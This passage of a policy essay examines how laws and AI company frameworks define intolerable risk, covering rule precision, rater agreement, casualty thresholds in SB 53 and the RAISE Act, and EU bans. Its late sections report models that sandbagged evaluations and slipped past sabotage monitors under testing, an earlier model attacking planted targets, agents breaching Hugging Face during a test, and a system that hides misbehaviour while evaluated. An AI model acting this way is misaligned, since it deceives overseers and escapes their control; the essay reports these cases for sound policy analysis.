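A near miss needs a stated response, or readers will take "tolerable" to mean "ignore". In the volunteer study, the response might be a larger test within a month. Near misses should also exclude conduct that the law forbids. A lender cannot call a small amount of illegal discrimination tolerable just because a larger amount appears next to it in a table.

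### How precise to be

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 30 kilometres an hour past the school" is a rule, and "drive carefully past the school" is a standard. Kaplow's (1992) classic economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterwards.

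Rules typically cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. Suppose a detailed rule costs $200,000 to write and $500 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $5,000 per use because specialists have to argue over every case. After 40 uses their total costs are equal, and from then on the rule is cheaper. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

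NIST's "catastrophic risks are present" is a standard, and the rewritten job-loss example is a rule. A standard gets its content when someone judges past conduct, and waiting for a disaster to learn what "catastrophic" meant would defeat the purpose of the guidance. Developers also face the relevant decision each time they release a model, so the rarity of catastrophes is a weak reason to save effort by choosing a standard.

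Rules can be too broad or too narrow, and people can plan around them. Under the job-loss example, 49,900 people in lasting poverty would count as tolerable, and an industry could avoid the rule by spreading its redundancies over 25 months instead of 24. Standards are harder to dodge, although a company can always choose the reading that suits it and defend it later.

Making a line easier to check can also make it a worse measure of the danger it is meant to prevent. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Most ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on whether regulatory red lines (limits that should bring a strong response from developers or governments) were a good idea. If a regulator drew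 a red line at AI writing 90% of a company's code, auditors could check it fairly easily. But one company could pass 90% while its engineers still reviewed every change, and another could lose track of its systems at 50%.

A list of examples is a compromise between the two. The organisation keeps a general standard, uses examples to settle some cases in advance, and judges new cases by how closely they resemble the examples. Precise examples are most worth the effort for decisions that come up often or where a mistake would be irreversible. For unfamiliar dangers, where nobody yet knows what to measure, a standard with one or two rough examples may be the best available.

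### Testing whether readers agree

An organisation can measure whether its examples are precise enough. It writes, say, 40 short cases that are not on its list, including a good number close to the line between tolerable and intolerable. Two people who did not help write the list then sort each case as intolerable or tolerable, without talking to each other. Suppose each calls half the cases intolerable, and the results are as follows.

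| | Rater B: intolerable | Rater B: tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: intolerable** | 17 | 3 |
| **Rater A: tolerable** | 3 | 17 |

They agree on 34 of the 40 cases, so the observed agreement is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85. Some of that could be luck. Two people who each tossed a coin would both say "intolerable" a quarter of the time and both say "tolerable" another quarter, which gives a chance agreement of 0.5. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

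kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

A kappa of 0.7 means the raters achieved 70% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

The choice of cases strongly affects the result. Suppose each rater calls only four of the 40 cases intolerable, and only one case is on both lists. They still agree on 34 cases, because both call 33 of them tolerable. But chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about 0.17. The raters agree that most cases are tolerable but hardly agree on which are intolerable. A report of "85% agreement" would not show this, so the organisation should publish the whole table.

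Forty cases is also a small sample, so a kappa of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Kappa values have conventional labels but no natural pass mark, so the organisation can learn more by comparing two pairs of raters. One pair gets only the general wording, and the other gets the wording with examples. If kappa is 0.3 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second, the examples have probably helped, though with samples this small it would be wise to repeat the test with more people.

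The six disagreements are more useful than the score because they show where the examples are unclear. If five of them concern how long a harm lasts, the examples need to state more clearly when a harm counts as reversible. The organisation can then rewrite the examples and test them again with new cases and new raters, since the original raters will remember their answers.

A high kappa shows that the raters agree, not that the line is in the right place. Two engineers from the same company might agree perfectly because they overlook the same victims. At least one rater should come from outside the company, ideally from a group that would bear the harm.

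### What people overlook when a list leaves it out

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) reports an experiment about cars that won't start, which is still a strong reason to be careful with lists. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

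The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh labeled "All Other Problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 delays caused by a car that failed to start, and to estimate how many belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

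People moved only a small part of the missing causes to "All Other Problems". They would have moved all of them if they had noticed what was missing. The last column below shows what that branch should have received, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw which tree | Share given to "All Other Problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 7.8% | – |
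| 29 students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students, without battery, fuel system and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 car mechanics, full tree | 6.0% | – |
| 16 car mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Those whose tree lacked the starting system, for instance, blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did only a little better. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully correct for what was missing.

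Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. A list with five examples about biological weapons and one about discrimination may similarly make biological weapons seem more important, even if its author only found the weapons easier to describe.

Estimating the causes of car trouble is different from judging whether an AI system is too dangerous, and the groups who saw the shortened trees were small. But the effect was large, and it appeared in professional mechanics. A risk officer who checks a new system against ten examples and finds no match could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

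Existing lists have gaps. Raman and colleagues say that their eight categories are not exhaustive and that they left out environmental risks. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, reports that its workshops converged on six areas, including loss of control and children's safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that mass surveillance is not among the six, although the campaign names it elsewhere as an example of a red line.

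Adding more examples will not close every gap. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that lists of forbidden outputs can never be complete, because each dangerous request can appear in endless wordings and contexts. It also argues that people tend to add an entry only after something has gone wrong. It proposes defining danger by the patterns of reasoning that lead a system to such outputs. That might cover more cases with fewer entries, but evaluators would need a reliable way to observe how a system reasons.

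Three simpler remedies help, though each has a limit:

- **A governing criterion.** The list opens with the general test that every example illustrates, such as "severe harm that the people affected cannot recover from". Readers can apply it to a case that nobody foresaw. They will also disagree about it more than about the examples, since it brings back the general wording that the examples were meant to clarify.
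- **A catch-all.** The list ends with "any other harm of similar severity". This stops a company from arguing that whatever is missing must be allowed. But "All Other Problems" was a catch-all too, and people put far too little in it. It works better as a task, in which the assessor has to describe two serious harms that are not on the list before signing off.
- **A review date.** Someone checks the list every six months, say, and after any serious incident. A new danger can still appear the week after a review. Reviewers who start from the old list are also likely to miss what it leaves out, so they should write down their own worst cases before they look at it.

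### Keeping instructions out of the examples

Precision has an obvious danger. An example that explains exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon may itself help someone make a weapon. The remedy is to be precise about the harm and the amount of help, and to leave out the method. A public example might read:

> In a supervised test with harmless stand-in materials, people with one year of university biology complete half of the difficult steps in making a dangerous pathogen, compared with a tenth when they have only internet search.

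This is enough for an evaluator to know who the volunteers are, what the baseline is and how large an effect counts, but it omits details that would help an attacker, such as which pathogen the testers had in mind, which steps are difficult and how anyone got past them. Those details belong in a restricted annex for the people who run the tests. Developers already divide their testing in much the same way. According to Raman and colleagues, open benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are quick and cheap, while closed tests by specialists are more accurate, partly because they can include sensitive details.

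Before publication, someone with specialist knowledge should read the examples together as well as individually, because five descriptions that are harmless alone could together reveal the most promising route to a weapon. An example based on a software flaw should not be published until the software's owner has fixed the flaw. If a company reviews any account that sends 20 suspicious requests in a day, it should not publish that number, because an attacker would stay below it.

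Secrecy makes the examples harder for outsiders to apply. To measure this effect, the organisation can run the agreement test with two pairs of raters, one that sees only the public text and one that also has the annex. If kappa is much lower for the first pair, too many cases depend on the hidden details, and the public wording needs revision. A company has no safety reason to keep most examples secret, since a description of lasting unemployment or unfair loan refusals, for instance, doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

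## Examples of sudden large-scale harm

The most developed examples in laws and company policies describe harmful events, such as terrorists releasing a pathogen, an attack cutting off a region's electricity, or an AI system acting outside anyone's control. These examples include figures more often than examples of discrimination or job loss do, possibly because an event has a date and a place, so investigators can count its victims and add up its costs.

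### The figures side by side

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates companies that develop "frontier models", a category that depends on how much computing power went into training. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" with two figures. The developer's work on such a model must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

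- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). An earlier text of the bill, also published by the Senate, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people.

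OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, follows California's figures. The company's own policy on the most serious risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, uses much higher figures for "severe harm".

| Document | People | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | In force |
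| New York RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss, ignoring falls in share value | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act, earlier text | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | Replaced |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or loss | Published in May 2026 |
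| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Version of April 2025; OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as California's in casualties and 200 times in money. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

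Other developers rely more on descriptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. When Anthropic announced the first version in 2023, it gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of such a risk. One threshold in the current policy concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April after readers pointed out that it was unclear. The threshold doesn't specify a harm, so readers have to infer what disaster might follow.

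The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refer to harm on a "severe" scale and give no death toll. An earlier version considered help for both experts and novices, but Raman and colleagues found that its weapons thresholds covered only biological attacks. Meta's February 2025 framework starts from outcomes and then identifies the abilities that could cause them. Its examples include an automated break-in to a well-protected company network and the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. These outcomes are easy to picture, but they don't set the number of victims that would make one catastrophic.

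### What the figures count

California's definition concerns a risk, so it can apply before anyone has died. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and neither this phrase nor NIST's wording specifies a probability.

The 50-person threshold includes both deaths and serious injuries, so an explosion that maimed 51 people and killed nobody would be large enough. OpenAI's legal framework mentions only fatalities with its figure, but it introduces the figure with "including" and also refers to California's definition.

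In practice, the conditions attached to the numbers may exclude more cases than the numbers do. The cases below are invented, and a court could interpret some of them differently.

| Case | Does the harm fit California's definition? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A group releases a pathogen with a model's expert help, and 300 people die | Yes | More than 50 people die in one incident, and the model helped with a weapon |
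| Five unconnected groups do the same, and each kills 20 people | Probably not | No single incident has more than 50 victims |
| A model attacks a payment network unsupervised, and shops lose $30 billion in sales | Unclear | Lost sales may not count as lost property |
| A criminal supervises a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, and 200 people die | Probably not | A cyberattack counts only if it lacks meaningful human oversight |
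| A hospital's ranking model misjudges patients, and 60 die over a year | No | There is no single incident, and the model does none of the three listed things |

None of these cases reaches the figures in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The power-grid case is the most surprising, because an attack on critical infrastructure is a standard example of an AI catastrophe. The definition covers a model that attacks the grid by itself, but it seems to leave out a criminal who uses the model as a tool, unless the model also escapes someone's control.

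Both laws exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This is a good baseline because a developer can claim the exclusion by citing a textbook that contains the same information, but not by citing a rival's model. The baseline will weaken as people copy models' answers into textbooks and websites.

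The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a loss in the value of equity as property damage. If an attack destroyed $200 million of equipment at a power company and the company's market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count, which is far below the act's damage threshold.

### Why these numbers mark what a law covers

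The figures in SB 53, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths, determine which risks a developer must assess and write about, not how many deaths society can bear. A large developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish and follow a framework that describes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies. Neither law requires the developer to stop when a risk reaches the statutory figures.

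New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish the required documents, failing to report an incident and breaking the developer's own framework, so the limits the developer wrote for itself matter most in decisions about release.

The history of the RAISE Act also suggests that nobody derived the numbers from a theory of what is tolerable. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of California's text while keeping some of New York's provisions. The deal lowered the casualty figure from "100 or more" to "more than 50".

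The earlier bill came closer to defining an intolerable risk because it barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act has no such ban. It covers more risks because its numerical threshold is lower, but it requires less of developers.

Some exclusions make sense only as limits on what a state wants to regulate. Both laws exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, although 60 deaths would be just as serious if a federal agency's lawful use of a model contributed to them. A frontier model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model just below that figure could be equally dangerous and not be covered. Other laws still apply to harms below these laws' thresholds, and New York's act states that its duties add to existing ones.

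Company policies and laws have also influenced each other. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI has since written a framework based on the legal definition of catastrophe, which notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. Several documents may therefore give the same figure only because their writers read one another's work.

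Both laws set a lower threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes a single death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer has 15 days to report such an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York.

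OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The conduct looks like an unsupervised cyberattack, which is on California's list, but the harm was far below the law's catastrophic threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The break-in was still a useful warning, which examples limited to deaths would miss. Whether it was a reportable incident would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and on what the episode showed about the risk of something worse.

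### The EU's list of systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A provider that signs the safety chapter must always assess four risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four categories:

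| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of how people behave, for example to interfere in an election |

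Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code does not specify a number of deaths for any of the four categories, and providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The European list is broader than California's in two ways. Its cyber offence category covers criminals who use a model as a tool, so it would include the power-grid case above. The list also includes harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in SB 53. OpenAI has developed this category least. It has three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release often works better for this risk than testing beforehand.

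### The Berkeley thresholds and the models of 2026

The UC Berkeley report by Raman and colleagues has thresholds for the same kinds of event, written mostly as capabilities. They date from February 2025, so they can be checked against later models. The best-documented of these is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The last column below is based on the literal wording of each threshold.

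| Danger | Berkeley threshold, in short | Had models crossed it by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and manuals for planning and carrying out an attack | Developers could not rule it out |
| Cyber operations | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks | Yes |
| Cyber operations | It changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new targets | Tests of the model alone cannot settle this |
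| Autonomy | It carries out open-ended machine-learning tasks that would contribute to critical steps in improving models | Very probably |
| Autonomy | It can copy itself, or get its own files out of the developer's hands | It depends on the security around it |
| Autonomy | People could use it to develop offensive autonomous weapons | Very probably, because the wording is so broad |
| Autonomy | It substantially speeds up research in AI, robotics or another sensitive field | Probably, at least in computer security |
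| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety | Largely, when testers told it to |

**Weapons.** In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic began applying stricter biological safeguards to leading models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than a finding that the models do help. According to OpenAI's framework, the company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

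A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date improves on Berkeley's undated "baseline sources". Both OpenAI and Berkeley expect some weapons to be harder to test for than others. OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats. It notes that nuclear weapons also require classified knowledge, rare materials and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the danger fully outside classified settings.

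The Berkeley wording leaves open whether to test the model with or without its safeguards. The choice could reverse the result, because a model that refuses a would-be attacker every time may be a very knowledgeable assistant once its safeguards are removed.

**Cyber operations.** A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had this level of ability, and on 1 September it announced that Astra did.

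In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on a public benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results go well beyond Berkeley's threshold, which requires only that a model can "assist" with novel or sophisticated attacks.

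The other cyber thresholds concern what happens outside the laboratory. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities before extending access for defensive work. Incident reports and repair times will show whether attackers or defenders gain more, but a system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards) cannot provide that evidence in advance.

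**Autonomy.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra models working as coding agents inside the company, and a simulation of their behaviour that drew on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Some of this kind of work very likely contributes to improving models. The threshold on autonomous weapons is even easier to cross, since a model that writes good software could be of some use in developing almost any modern weapon.

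Self-copying is different because whether a model can do it depends partly on its surroundings. A model might be able to copy its files from a carelessly configured server but not from an encrypted one behind several layers of approval. OpenAI encrypted Astra's files and tightened access to them, which reduces the risk but also means that "capable of self-replication" describes a model and its setting together. An evaluator has to specify the setting before there is a definite answer to whether a model fits that description.

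A capability also differs from a tendency to use it. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible security tasks and planted tempting targets nearby to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, attacked the targets in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Under a capability threshold, Astra still counts as the more dangerous model.

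That comparison is reassuring only if the tests show how a model really behaves. Raman and colleagues included deception of evaluators because a model that can tell a test from real use might hide a dangerous ability, pass the test, and then help a terrorist once it is widely available.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Because the threshold is worded as "capable of", these results meet most of it. Whether Astra meets the word "persistently" is less certain, because success in a set of tests does not show that a model could keep up a deception for months. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra broke safety restrictions less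 often overall than its predecessor.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Readers should weigh good results against the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the model's awareness that it may be in a test. The same caution applies whenever a developer reports that a model does not pose one of the other dangers. Once deception is possible, evaluators can still trust a demonstration of a dangerous ability, but they have less reason to conclude that a model lacks an ability it doesn't show.

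### What a crossed threshold means

Developers had crossed several "intolerable" thresholds by September 2026, if the thresholds' wording is taken literally. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the company's Critical level.

OpenAI reasoned that it had added enough protection. It had delayed parts of Astra's development, limited access to the most advanced cyber functions and added monitoring that can stop a suspicious task. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past other safeguards, such as separate programs that look for misuse. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds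 of billions of dollars in damage.

This is consistent with the Seoul commitments, which concern the risk left after safeguards, and with the Berkeley report, in which crossing a threshold need not mean a halt. Raman and colleagues set their thresholds low because nobody had reliable estimates of the risk. If the red line is a model that copies itself, for example, the threshold should be set several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety.

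But a margin is useful only if people know it is a margin. A reader who sees the word "intolerable" beside an ability that companies now sell may conclude that the researchers raised a false alarm. A few months without a catastrophe would be poor evidence for that. If a model brought a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of getting through the first three months without one would be 99.5%.

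A model can cross a capability threshold without making a catastrophe likely. An example of unacceptable risk can avoid confusing the two by naming the users, the safeguards and the target: "With its public safeguards in place, the model lets people without security training break into a realistic copy of a hospital network." Evaluators could test this again after each change to the safeguards.

Thresholds can also become outdated. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August, two weeks before the Critical rating, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. There is a good case for doing so, because once a product has reached the framework's highest level, the framework cannot distinguish it from a more dangerous successor. The rewrite could also be the kind of line-moving that the Future of Life Institute warned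 about. Outsiders can more easily tell which it is if the company keeps the old threshold and adds a higher one.

### Whether catastrophes crowd out present harms

Many critics think that lists like these focus on the wrong risks. Raman and colleagues describe this objection themselves, citing work by Heidy Khlaaf, Deborah Raji and others. The critics argue that frameworks focused on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities can neglect hazards from models already in use, including small specialised ones. Such frameworks also leave out slow damage, such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic norms, and so let companies avoid responsibility for it.

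OpenAI's framework partly supports this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 revision requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Unfair loan refusals could fail on novelty alone, because lenders discriminated long before AI. These criteria also favour dangers that somebody already knows how to measure. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people on a large scale.

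*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the working group that advised Newsom before SB 53, also narrowed its subject. It does not cover AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres or the full range of misuse, and presents these as further work for others. That is reasonable for one report, but it becomes a problem if the legislature acts on the report and nobody does that work.

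Still, a company can work on both. Astra's system card includes tests on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance among users under 18, and the model did better than its predecessor on all of them. But the card only compares these scores with the previous model's, so a reader can't tell what score would have been too low for release. For cyber risk, OpenAI had published a definition of Critical capability more than a year before Astra met it.

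The main reply to the critics is that society can learn from some harms and not from others. If a lender's model treats a group unfairly, a regulator can find the pattern, order compensation and make the lender change the model. This is slow and often inadequate, but later applicants benefit. An engineered pandemic might leave no comparable chance to correct the mistake. Bommasani and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how likely such harms are, but they recommend that policymakers use modelling, simulations and historical experience as well as observed harm, because some of the damage could be irreversible.

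Suppose a chatbot contributes to 200 deaths a year, one at a time, while another model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. The epidemic's expected toll is 100 deaths a year, half that of the chatbot. Giving the epidemic priority therefore requires a reason beyond expected deaths, and the best one is irreversibility. The company can repair the chatbot after the first deaths, but the epidemic would do all its damage at once and could overwhelm the hospitals that everyone else depends on.

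Irreversibility is a good reason to set limits on catastrophic risks before the evidence is complete, but it does not justify waiting for evidence about every other risk. The 200 deaths were also irreversible, and a company that can foresee such deaths has the same reason to act before the first one. Irreversible harm is not always physical. If a manipulation campaign decides a close election, monitoring may uncover it a month later, but courts seldom order a new vote.

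## Examples of harm to individuals, rights and society

Many harms from AI affect people one at a time or build up over years, so they never meet a threshold such as California's of 50 casualties in a single incident. European Union law has the fullest official set of examples of such harms.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists practices that pose an unacceptable risk to people's fundamental rights and to the Union's values. Companies and public bodies may not sell or use AI systems for them in the EU. The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025:

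- manipulating or deceiving people in a way that is likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
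- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer, for example, their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with a few exceptions such as the search for specific victims

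The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) appeared two days later. They explain the bans over more than 130 pages, with many examples of practices that are and are not prohibited. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

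A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €140 million. Because the penalties are heavy, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly. It also calls its examples "merely indicative", since each case needs its own assessment.

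### Inside and outside four of the bans

The table takes one practice from each side of four bans.

| Ban | Inside | Outside | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A well-being chatbot plays on users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, so that some risk a heart attack | A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, which is briefly uncomfortable | Whether significant harm is likely |
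| Exploiting vulnerability | A system aims advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in low-income postcodes | A system aims advertisements at people by their model of phone or how often they travel | Whether the targeting singles out people in a vulnerable situation |
| Social scoring | A welfare agency estimates the risk of benefit fraud from unrelated facts, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media | An insurer raises a driver's premium in proportion to speeding recorded by a device in the car | Whether the data are relevant and the consequence is proportionate |
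| Emotion recognition at work | A call centre tracks its employees' anger through their webcams and voices | A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Whose emotions the system infers |

The two call-centre examples are the clearest because the software could be identical in both, with only one fact different. Two inspectors working independently would very probably agree on which call centre broke the law. They wouldn't need to show that any employee had suffered, because the ban covers the use itself. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites* led with this ban, perhaps because readers could easily picture it.

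The manipulation ban is harder to apply because it has four conditions, including significant harm. The Commission tells regulators to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, how effects accumulate, and whether the harm lasts, but it gives no figures. Deaths and serious injuries count as significant, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't. Inspectors could easily disagree about cases in between, such as six weeks of insomnia.

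Another of the Commission's pairs of examples has the same weakness. The ban covers a companion app whose human-like manner makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour. It doesn't cover an app with a similar manner that makes users more engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A developer needs evidence about users to tell which app it has built, because the design doesn't show this, and there may be no such evidence for a new product.

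The ban applies to a system that distorts people's behaviour even if nobody intended it to, because a model can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from the human feedback used to train it. The Commission's examples include a system that detects when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. Such a system may be illegal if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

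The provider's efforts to prevent harm matter. A chatbot that occasionally makes things up will probably fall outside the ban if the company has warned users and added safeguards, and if nobody deploys it in a sensitive field such as health or elections. Similarly, a system that disadvantages poor people because of skewed training data doesn't automatically exploit their vulnerability. But the Commission considers it exploitation if the provider knows the system discriminates unlawfully, expects significant harm and fails to correct the discrimination.

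### Examples written after the harm

In March 2023, news outlets reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company, Character.AI, that October. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves as an example of prohibited manipulation. The EU AI Act already contained the general ban, but the Commission published this example of how it applies to chatbots almost two years after the first of these reports.

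Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated sexual images of real people, took longer to address. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude was already turning ordinary photographs of women into nude images. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which help viewers who might believe an image is real but do little for the person shown in it.

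Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. In July 2026, the EU added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems as a reason for the change. According to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), the bans take effect on 2 December 2026.

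One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Neither requires proof of significant harm, and neither sets a minimum number of victims. In the text that the Council of the European Union approved, a provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

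- The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
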